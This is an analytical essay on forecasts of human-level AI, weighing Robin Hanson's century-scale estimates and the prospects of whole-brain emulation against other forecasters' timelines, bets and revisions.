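Nvidia's revenue has since grown faster than the straight line Erdil described. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, an August 2026 Fortune article, reports 106 percent growth in a year. Over that year, annualised revenue rose by about $50 billion per quarter, two and a half times the rate he had described. Revenue is now roughly in line with his constant-percentage extrapolation. This removes one of his reasons for expecting growth to slow, but one good year doesn't rule out a slowdown, and chip sales reflect what buyers hope to earn from AI as well as what they already earn.

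Erdil has already revised his views for this sort of reason. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with two other forecasters, his median for automating 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, while theirs were 13 and 4. In an early 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, he said 30 years for a similar milestone. He had learned the most from AI companies' revenue, whose growth he had expected to slow sooner. He had thought the leading developers might earn between $30 billion and $100 billion a year after a decade. If the reports from 2026 are right, OpenAI and Anthropic each reached that range in less than three years.

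He also recalled that before he knew much about AI, he would have guessed about 200 years until the economy grew by 30 percent a year. That was an outside view much like Hanson's, and he gave it up when he looked at AI in more detail.

Besiroglu told Patel that $500 billion in revenue for OpenAI would change his mind, but that $100 billion would not change it much, because people spend that much on all sorts of things. He also wanted to see a system finish a new computer game without having read any guides to it.

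### Bets that have come due

Hanson lost his best-known bet on AI's earnings to Alex Tabarrok, over whether GPT models would bring in $1 billion. Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that Metaculus forecasters had put the chances at about even, and he took their uncertainty as a sign that no revolution was near. OpenAI's reported run rate in September 2026 was seventy times the $1 billion in the bet.

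Another bet, less directly about money, came due on 23 July 2026. Hanson had given the writer Calum Chace odds of 50 to 1 against AI with "full human level common sense" by that date. Those odds made sense only if he was about 98 percent sure of winning. The wording is open to dispute, since the models of 2026 can finish months of programming work but can also mistake a pair of hands for two people.

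Hanson has also said he would be happy to bet that human-level AI won't arrive within thirty years. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet between other people that will settle sooner. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. They measure the growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. They put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so they break even on average if their chance of winning is one in five. Hanson's timeline would put him on Moll's side.

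## Why scanning brains was expected to be faster

Hanson's long estimate for programmed AI mattered to him mainly in comparison with his estimate for emulations, because the scenario in his book depends on emulations arriving before any other machine can do the work as cheaply. He estimates that emulations will take roughly a century, but he doesn't think that date is central. Even if they took several centuries, they would still come first if programmed AI took longer.

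In his TED talk, Hanson lists three technologies that emulation needs, none of them good enough yet:

- cheap, fast computers that do many calculations in parallel
- scans of an individual brain that show which cells are where, what type each one is and what it connects to
- a computer model of each type of cell, which takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out

Hanson argues that if engineers connect good enough cell models in the way a good enough scan shows, the result will behave like the original brain. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked him why engineers should be able to emulate a brain that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that engineers only have to understand how each type of cell processes signals, not why the whole arrangement works. He added that people have built working replacements for many other organs they only partly understand.

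On this view, emulating a brain is a large job that uses familiar kinds of engineering, while programming a mind requires first finding out what to write. Sandberg and Bostrom drew much the same contrast in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They thought emulation had a well-defined goal that could be reached by extending existing technology, whereas there was no clear way to measure how far AI was from success.

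### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, which Hanson attended. It sorts possible emulations into eleven levels of detail. A level 1 emulation describes only what the mind does at a high level, as in classic AI, while a level 11 emulation includes the quantum behaviour of molecules. Programmers need less understanding to build the more detailed emulations, because the physics of small parts is simpler than the function of a brain region, but they need far more computing power.

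These are the estimates Sandberg and Bostrom gave for a human brain at four of the levels:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for a $1 million supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons, their connections and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 2019 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents within each cell | 10²² | 10⁴ | 2033 |
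| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10¹⁴ | 2111 |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. For levels 4 to 6, the participants wanted scans that resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide.

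Emulating a brain is feasible only if the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in that computer's memory and can ignore the voltages in its circuits, because small differences in voltage don't change the bits.

They also list several degrees of success. A model might show brain-like activity, such as a sleep state, without being able to learn. A better one would have the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an even better one would keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain it copies. Hanson's economy needs emulations that can perform all the tasks of an ordinary job, which is close to the highest degree of success on the list.

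The roadmap's first hardware date has passed, and it was too early. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that brain simulations use, so reaching 10¹⁸ operations a second takes about 15,000 chips, which cost far more than a million dollars. But companies now build computers of that size, so the roadmap seems to have been wrong about the price more than about whether anyone could build the machine.

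### Sandberg's dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned these requirements into a forecast. His program invented 100,000 possible futures. For each one it drew at random:

- the level of detail that an emulation needs, and from that the computing power
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data and levelling off eventually
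- a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning whole brains begins
- the time scanning then takes, about ten years with a standard deviation of ten
- the time researchers need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of thirty years

In each future, emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies is ready. Among the futures in which it arrives, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 percent have it before 2040. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never become good enough.

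Hanson thought the model too pessimistic about computers. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, he complained that an earlier version, with a median of 2059, had the price of computing approach an absolute floor by about 2040. In his revised paper, Sandberg grants that a price floor isn't obviously right and adds a version in which prices keep falling exponentially.

The bigger weakness is in the neuroscience, which Sandberg calls the hardest part to estimate. He says there is probably no way to estimate it, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until they know what kind of problem it is. He assumed the problem has a solution and guessed how long it would take. He acknowledges that the forecast mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should take it with "a great deal of salt".

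Hanson's two estimates have different kinds of support. For programmed AI, he had a rough rate of progress from people who had watched their fields for twenty years. He never asked neuroscientists what fraction of the way to working cell models they had come in twenty years, and the best published forecast uses a guess for that figure. Hanson's estimate of a century for brain scanning is more cautious than Sandberg's fifty years, but it isn't based on a measured rate either.

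### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

Scanning has made the clearest progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field. A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, shows every neuron and the synapses where neurons connect. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice.

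| Animal | Neurons in the brain | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 (whole body) | Everything, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | The whole adult brain, in both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007 percent of the brain |

The piece of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

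The cost of checking made mapping a whole mouse brain look unaffordable. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging one would cost $200 million to $300 million and that correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The work would take up to 17 years. Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd at the time.

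He has since changed his mind and now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough. One reason is expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue up to twenty times so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections. Another is protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, making it easier to follow. The third is better tracing software from Google. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain this way. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project, uses a budget of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human.

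The cost of mapping a neuron provides a check on Hanson's estimate of roughly a century. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it fell from $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. It therefore halved roughly every five years. At that pace it would reach $1 around 2060, when mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion, and one cent around 2095, when it would cost $860 million. Those dates fit Hanson's estimate well, but they could be too late, because researchers in the field expect $1 per neuron by about 2030, or too early, because human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

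This extrapolation assumes a constant percentage improvement. People went from mapping the worm's 300 neurons to the fly's 140,000 in 38 years, and a linear extrapolation from that average rate would give an implausible forecast of more than 20 million years to map a human brain. Hanson's division of twenty years by 5 or 10 percent is also a linear extrapolation, so some of the gap between the routes may come from extrapolating one linearly and the other exponentially.

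### Worms and flies in software

Researchers have known the wiring of the worm C. elegans for forty years, and a 1980s computer could have run simple models of all 300 of its neurons. If a wiring diagram were nearly enough to simulate a brain, they should have had a working simulation of the worm long ago.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. It models the worm's cells, muscles and body, and the simulated worm can crawl. Unlike real worms, it can't find food by smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow values from other animals. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can't sense its own movements. A newer model, BAAIWorm, includes feedback from the surroundings and wriggles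 toward a target in a realistic zigzag, but it can't learn either, because its connections never change.

Critics of emulation often cite the worm, but Schons replies that the obstacle is data, and that small animals aren't necessarily easy to measure. To set a model's parameters correctly, researchers have to record what each neuron does in a living animal. The worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) would still start with the worm, but a model of the whole animal would require several kinds of experiment on the same worm and data from many worms.

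His answer is reasonable, but it doesn't help Hanson much. A century-long forecast has to include the time needed to collect the data, and forty years haven't been enough to collect it for 300 neurons.

The fly gives emulation better support. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons. They fed signals for sugar into its taste neurons and let the activity spread through the network. The resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, for both feeding and grooming. Each neuron in the model was very simple, so the wiring seems to explain most of the match for those behaviours. But the researchers silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering, and the model doesn't reproduce flight, courtship, learning or song.

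At the other extreme, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has. The experiment shows that a computer can handle that many neurons, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the simulation resembles anybody's brain.

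### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In one experiment on the worm, researchers switched on individual neurons with light and watched the others respond, to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring predicts. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no connection with. The worm has more than 300 signalling molecules of one such kind alone, and some act within seconds. A wiring diagram shows none of this, so it isn't enough on its own, and Zanichelli and colleagues call working out a neuron's function from its structure an unsolved problem.

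Recording every neuron in a human brain won't solve it either. Schons estimates that this would take about 17 trillion measurements a second. The largest recordings now make about 20 million, by measuring a million mouse neurons about twenty times a second. Researchers may never close that gap, because light doesn't reach deep into the brain and electrodes damage it. They plan to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, and then apply the rules to larger brains that they can only scan.

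This plan depends on exactly the cell models that Hanson lists as his third requirement, and the hardest part of those models is how cells change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network. An emulation also needs the rules by which neurons respond to signals, and the rules by which their connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear. (The author wrote the post with help from a language model, and says that its appendices are mostly the model's work, so its numbers deserve a check. Those below agree with one another.)

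The rules for an emulation's first few seconds look manageable, because physiologists have tested the equations for how neurons fire for decades. The rules for hours and days are much less certain, partly because the microscopes that can see synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch a particular synapse in that detail over a week. Small chemical changes also matter a great deal to learning, as the effects of antidepressants, sedatives and lost sleep suggest. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might begin as a recognisable person and then gradually think and behave differently.

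Until somebody fills this gap, emulations would be nearly useless for Hanson's purposes. An emulation with frozen connections might behave sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't remember the morning's instructions in the afternoon, so no employer could use it. Hanson may be right that engineers needn't understand the brain as a whole, but they still have to understand each cell well enough to predict how years of experience will change it.

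The cost of finding out depends on how many measurements it takes. The post estimates about $100 million for a million measurements of single neurons in a dish, and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million, but nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. Either sum is affordable, and researchers would mostly have to do this work once, not separately for each person, because most differences between people are probably in the wiring.

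### From a mouse to a person

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* works out what that means for scanning, measured in microscopes multiplied by years:

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes, at current speed | 190,000 | $100 billion |
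| Expansion microscopy, at current speed | 900,000 | Not given |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics, not yet combined | 16,000 | $4 billion |

In the last case, 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year with one or two thousand people preparing tissue. Before compression, a human brain scanned at the necessary resolution would fill more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of storage. Correcting every neuron by hand would take people 300 billion hours, at the 3.5 hours per neuron they spent on the human sample. Software has to do nearly all of that work, and it is improving quickly.

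None of this looks impossible within a century. But scanning a brain destroys it. If researchers learn afterwards that they missed an important molecule, they have to start again with another person's brain, so they will want to succeed with several mice before trying a human.

Computers have turned out to be the easiest of Hanson's three requirements. Schons estimates that a simple model of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs, most of which would spend their time moving data rather than calculating. The forum post estimates 10,000 to 40,000 for a more detailed model. AI companies already run clusters of that size. In Sandberg's model, computing was the last technology to arrive in 56 percent of the futures where emulation succeeded, and neuroscience was last in 35 percent. If he ran the model again with today's hardware, neuroscience would presumably come last much more often. Sandberg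 warned that when neuroscience comes last, emulation could arrive suddenly after a long period without visible progress, and then run in large numbers at once.

Emulation also receives much less money than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and its funding, according to the forum post, is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Hanson compared the two routes at their past rates of progress, but AI has since received thousands of times more money than emulation. With the same investment, scanning might well have kept up.

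### Whether programmers could use the pieces first

Partial success in brain research could also change the order Hanson expected. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers are very unlikely to emulate a whole brain without first emulating many of its parts. At each step they would know enough to copy some ability of the brain, which AI developers could then use. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom similarly listed pattern recognition and AI among the uses for partial results.

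Hanson replies that programmers learn little from other people's tangled code, especially when they have only the version the machine runs. He doubts that inspecting emulated circuits would even double the speed of progress in programmed AI.

The reply works well against people who hope to extract a theory of intelligence from a scan, but less well against people who would use a piece of brain without understanding it. Emulation depends on copying code that nobody understands, and engineers who can do that with a whole brain might also do it with just a visual system, then train an ordinary network to use its output. Hanson could answer that tangled code can't be separated into usable pieces. That may be true of the brain, but the Berkeley group got a sensible feeding response from a fly's brain after silencing most of it.

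Recent history supports Hanson's reply about the size of the effect. Language models improved enormously while neuroscientists were still mapping fly brains, and little of the improvement seems to have come from brain scans. The forum post estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. But the rapid progress in programmed AI weakens his forecast.

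### Which route forecasters expect

Forecasters mostly expect another route to human-level AI to succeed before brain emulation. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) stood at 1 percent in October 2025, with 434 participants. The forecast date in Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. A third Metaculus question, by will_aldred (2024), is whether anyone will have uploaded a human mind within five years after AGI arrives, and it also stands at about 1 percent.

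These forecasters rate emulation so low because they expect other kinds of AI much sooner, not because they think emulation is especially slow. Their date for it is only nine years later than Sandberg's median and well within Hanson's century.

The 1 percent also overstates the disagreement a little. Metaculus will count neither yes nor no if neither route succeeds before 2060. Hanson's scenario, in which emulation takes up to a century and programmed AI takes several, would most likely void the question. The forecast therefore doesn't show which route would come first if both took longer. It covers only cases in which one succeeds before 2060, and in those cases even Hanson might not bet on emulation.

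*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a short online explainer, reports that researchers also tend to believe the first AGI won't come from emulation, though opinions differ. This is weaker evidence than a survey would be. The forum post's author expects AGI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and sees little overlap between that timeline and any realistic date for emulation.

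People who work on emulation are hopeful about it. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) thought the most likely of their four scenarios was one in which emulation succeeds. One of the two biggest uncertainties, in their view, was tiny probes that record from inside a living brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicted emulations of small animals within several years and of a human perhaps within our lifetime. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades. If they are right, Hanson's estimate for emulation will hold up, and his prediction that it would come first will fail only because the other route to human-level AI moved so fast.

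### Programmed AI after the first emulations

Among people who accept that emulations will arrive first, the most common objection Hanson hears is that programmed AI would follow within hours, so the age of emulations would be too short to be worth a book.

Hanson answers that ten economic doublings would remain halfway through the wait, and that emulations would get through them in about ten months. He expects a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, so those ten months would feel to the emulations like more than eight hundred years, long enough for whole cultures to come and go.

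He estimates that the number of remaining doublings would fall to five if studying emulated brains doubled the speed of AI research relative to everything else. It would rise to twenty if half of the economy's growth came from making more emulations, with no new ideas. He also expects computer hardware to improve more slowly than it used to, which would slow AI progress relative to other fields.

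The main objection is that emulated researchers would speed up AI far more than they would speed up anything else. Hanson gives an extreme version. The world has had about a thousand AI researchers at a time, but an economy of emulations could run a million copies of the best ones, each a hundred times as productive as the average researcher and a million times as fast. Research would go a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of it would take a tenth of a second.

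He has several replies:

- Running a mind a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. A million such minds would cost as much as a trillion ordinary emulations, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them.
- The same method would speed up most other kinds of research. The economy would then double sooner, and the number of doublings before programmed AI would stay about the same.
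- The most successful researchers were partly lucky in their choice of problem, and their copies would do less well on other problems.
- Progress may grow only with the square root of the number of researchers.

Assuming that research speeds up only with the square root of effort helps his argument less than it seems to. A hundred billion times the effort would still make research 316,000 times as fast, so three centuries of work would take about eight hours, as the objectors said. The point about cost is much stronger, because it rules out that much effort at the start.

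But shortening the age of emulations would take less effort than that. To finish the remaining 150 years of work in ten months, AI research would have to go 180 times as fast as today, which takes about 32,000 times the effort under the square-root rule. Starting from a thousand researchers, that means 32 million emulations working at human speed. An economy with billions of emulations could spare that many. If the expected gain were large enough, it could spare a hundred times as many, which would cut the ten months to one. Starting from a hundred thousand researchers, finishing in ten months would take 3.2 billion emulations and finishing in one month would take 320 billion, so Hanson's ten months would look more plausible.

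So his conclusion depends mostly on his second reply, that investors would put similar effort into everything else. That seems doubtful for this technology, because whoever first built a machine that worked more cheaply than an emulation could take over most of the economy's jobs, and few other inventions would offer a comparable reward.

The number of doublings also depends on his assumption that emulations arrive halfway through the wait. If programmed AI were already 90 percent of the way to human level when the first emulation started work, two doublings would remain, and the age of emulations would last about two months.

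## Other estimates of a century or more, and who has revised them

### Hanson's later dates

Hanson has narrowed the long lead he gave emulation over programmed AI in his book. When the technology outlet Return asked several people when they thought AGI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving, Hanson answered roughly 2150. He guessed that emulation was only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first. His answer is undated, but he mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as demonstrations then in the news, so it probably dates from between 2021 and 2023.

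| When | What he was estimating | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Programmed AI at the past pace | At least a century, maybe a great many |
| 2016 | Half of the subfields at the past pace | Two to four centuries |
| 2017 | Computers as capable as the brain | A century or so with emulation, two to four without |
| 2019 | Human-level AI | At least a century, perhaps several |
| 2021–2023 | Human-level AI by any route | Median of about 2150 |

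The 2150 date by itself doesn't revise the claim, because it covers whichever route succeeds first. It is a few decades later than the emulation date he gave IEEE Spectrum in 2017. He supported the 2150 date by citing AI's small share of income and didn't mention the poll.

These odds revise his earlier view. His 2017 answer implied emulation around 2117 and programmed AI after 2217, which would make emulation much more likely to come first. To call it only a bit more likely, he must have moved the two dates much closer together or become much less sure of them. If "a bit more likely" means 55 percent, and the date doesn't depend on the route, he was giving language models about a 22 percent chance (half of the remaining 45) of reaching human level first and before 2150. That is hard to reconcile with the book, which expected programmed AI to be less than halfway to human level when emulations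 arrived.

A shorter figure comes from an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, probably recorded in 2023. Its list of topics includes "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years", or between 2083 and 2113. But the topic just before it is "A several century innovation pause". Hanson has argued elsewhere that falling birth rates will shrink the world economy and nearly stop innovation for a long time, so the 60 to 90 years are most likely the time left before the pause, not a new median.

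If he is right about the pause, a single median date can be misleading. A 55 percent chance of human-level AI before the pause puts the median within the next 90 years, while a 45 percent chance puts it after the pause, several centuries later.

Hanson doesn't appear to have published a newer median, so it is unclear whether the progress of 2025 and 2026 has changed his estimate. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he would trust people with long experience in AI, who can list the simplifying assumptions behind a success like AlphaGo. He said he would be "very surprised" to find anyone with broad experience who thought human-level AI was almost here.

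### Rodney Brooks

The best-known veteran on Hanson's side is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who began graduate work in AI in January 1976. He co-founded iRobot, which has put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes. In an interview published by Luckbox, he told the writer Martin Ford that iRobot also shipped six robots to the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant within 48 hours.

In 2017 Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people were "well over 100 years" away, and perhaps many hundreds. He gave 50 to 100 years for a machine that matched a dog. The next year, Ford asked the people he interviewed for a book on AI when human-level AI would arrive. According to Packt, his publisher, five declined to guess and 18 gave a year. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) contrasts the earliest guess,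 Kurzweil's 2029, with the latest, Brooks's 2200. Brooks thought machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029.

The 18 answers averaged 2099, or 2093 without Brooks's. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, from May 2019, Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks.

Brooks argued in that post that a machine with all human abilities could drive a car, so it can't arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who used to lead Google's self-driving project, thought driverless cars would join ordinary traffic over the next 30 to 50 years. Since Brooks considers driving much easier than general intelligence, he concluded that general intelligence must be much further away.

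Brooks's logic is valid, but it doesn't support a date as late as 2200. Thirty to fifty years from 2019 is 2069 at the latest, and the other 131 years come from Brooks's sense of how much harder the rest is. Urmson may also have been describing how long the cars would take to spread. A reader quoted him as expecting small deployments within five years, though Brooks insisted that Urmson meant 30 to 50 years until a car could drive anywhere without help. Urmson was also presumably assuming that nobody would build a general AI first, because such a machine could also drive. If so, his forecast can't be used to show that general AI will come later.

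Brooks gave a different reason in an interview with the technology writer Om Malik, which the blog post *best thing i read this week* (2025) quotes. He compared AI researchers to Isaac Newton, who tried to make gold by alchemy. Newton was bound to fail because turning one element into another takes a nuclear reaction, and nobody at the time knew that atoms had nuclei. If AI researchers are also working with "the wrong kind of stuff", Brooks said, AGI could be 300 years away.

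The dates are similar to Hanson's, but the reason conflicts with his view that progress comes from many small advances. It also makes an early arrival more likely. A single discovery that takes 300 years on average, and is equally likely in any year, has about a 15 percent chance of coming within 50 years.

### Brooks's yearly scorecard

Brooks has tested his judgement more than most forecasters. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

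Brooks's record on robots is good. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, and by the start of that year he knew of none that could cope with clutter and even a single step. He also predicted that before 2028 no robot would help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In mid-2026 he marked that prediction correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because no one had reliably demonstrated even one of the tasks.

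He expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. He attributes this to companies collecting the wrong data and training robots on the wrong thing. A working robot has to control forces and the momentum of real objects, but the usual training methods are designed to cancel these out as unwanted effects.

His record on language is mixed. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. Language models fit both parts of the prediction, but he admits he had "no idea" they would be the next big thing. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and now thinks that was too optimistic.

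Most of Brooks's predictions give the earliest year something could happen, so they are wrong if progress is faster than he expects. Progress in robotics hasn't been faster, and anyone who expects capable household robots soon should give that considerable weight. But none of his AI predictions covers programming, mathematics or office work, where progress has been fastest. He acknowledges that coding assistants have made real progress in the past year or so, but calls programming a "narrow use field".

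His predictions closest to human-level AI will take much longer to check. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050. His good record so far therefore supports his scepticism about robots much more than his estimate of 300 years.

### Veterans who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, used to think that machines could in principle match the human mind, but that this was so far off he needn't worry about it. In a 2023 interview on the channel Game Thinking TV, he said this belief was collapsing. Computers had mastered many things he had thought beyond them, including chess, Go, translation and finally fluent conversation.

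Hofstadter was most surprised by how language models work. He had long argued that thinking depends on loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back on itself. The network inside a language model passes signals in only one direction to produce each word, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come from that. (The model also takes its own earlier words as input, which gives it a loop of a kind.) He now feared that machines would soon eclipse people. Even so, that summer in *The Atlantic* he criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

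Hofstadter gave up his long timeline because his main reason for it no longer held. This justifies dropping the old estimate, but it doesn't show how long human-level AI will take.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, revised his estimate in 2023. He told a US Senate subcommittee that July that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Systems such as ChatGPT had improved much faster than he expected, mostly through more data and computing. He has since turned to AI safety, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design capable AI without goals of its own.

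His revision mostly changed the early end of the range. Before 2023 he thought human-level AI might take decades or centuries. Afterwards he still allowed for decades, but he also thought it might take only a few years, and he no longer included centuries.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has revised his view more recently and more dramatically. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him describing his position as the sceptical one of 2006, honestly updated for late 2026. Aaronson says he would have agreed twenty years ago that the news of recent weeks looked like the beginning of a singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding. He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

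Long experience in AI no longer reliably goes with long timelines. Hofstadter and Bengio both have the experience Hanson asked for in 2019, and neither would now reassure him that human-level AI is far away, though Bengio's range is too wide to count as "almost there". Aaronson is a weaker example, since he made his name in quantum computing. But Brooks, who has spent fifty years in the field, hasn't changed his estimate.

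People can doubt present methods and still expect human-level AI in less than a century. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that current techniques weren't strong enough for hard problems in language and common sense. But he expected somebody to find better ones, so he thought machines might read and reason about new situations as fluently as people within 20 to 50 years.

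### A proof that learning is intractable

Past rates of progress would hardly matter if mathematics ruled out the method. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make roughly this argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method she likes and has perfect data about how people behave. Her task has three parts:

- She draws examples from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it.
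- From these she must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that chooses a fitting behaviour in new situations.
- The program doesn't have to be good. It only has to beat random guessing by a margin that isn't negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this quickly for every *D* unless NP ⊆ BPP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and BPP is the class it can solve quickly using random choices. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in BPP. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows exponentially instead, describing situations in slightly more detail can multiply the work many times, and faster chips soon stop helping.

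The proof uses a reduction to show that a fast method for the engineer's task would also solve a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. That problem is to distinguish data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no reasonably short program predicts better than chance.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution *D*. A method that fails on some distributions may work well on the one that human behaviour produces. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than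 others. A method whose bias suits human behaviour could learn it quickly and still fail on artificial data.

The objection seems right. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is also intractable in the worst case, yet delivery companies routinely plan good routes. Language models do far better than chance at continuing a wide range of human writing, which suggests that this part of human behaviour isn't a worst case. Defenders of the proof could answer that writing is a small part of what people do, and that the computation needed will grow explosively as the range of situations grows. That may happen, but the theorem doesn't show it for real behaviour.

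Even if the proof applied to real behaviour, it wouldn't give a date. It would rule out learning human behaviour from examples, but not emulation, which copies the brain that produces the behaviour. In that respect it would support Hanson's claim about which route comes first.

### Multiplying ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, take a different approach. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI a chance of between 10 and 45 percent by 2043. The contest's definition was demanding. People had to be able to train the AI quickly and affordably to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to require use on a large scale by that year. They list ten things that must happen and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have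 happened:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
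| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

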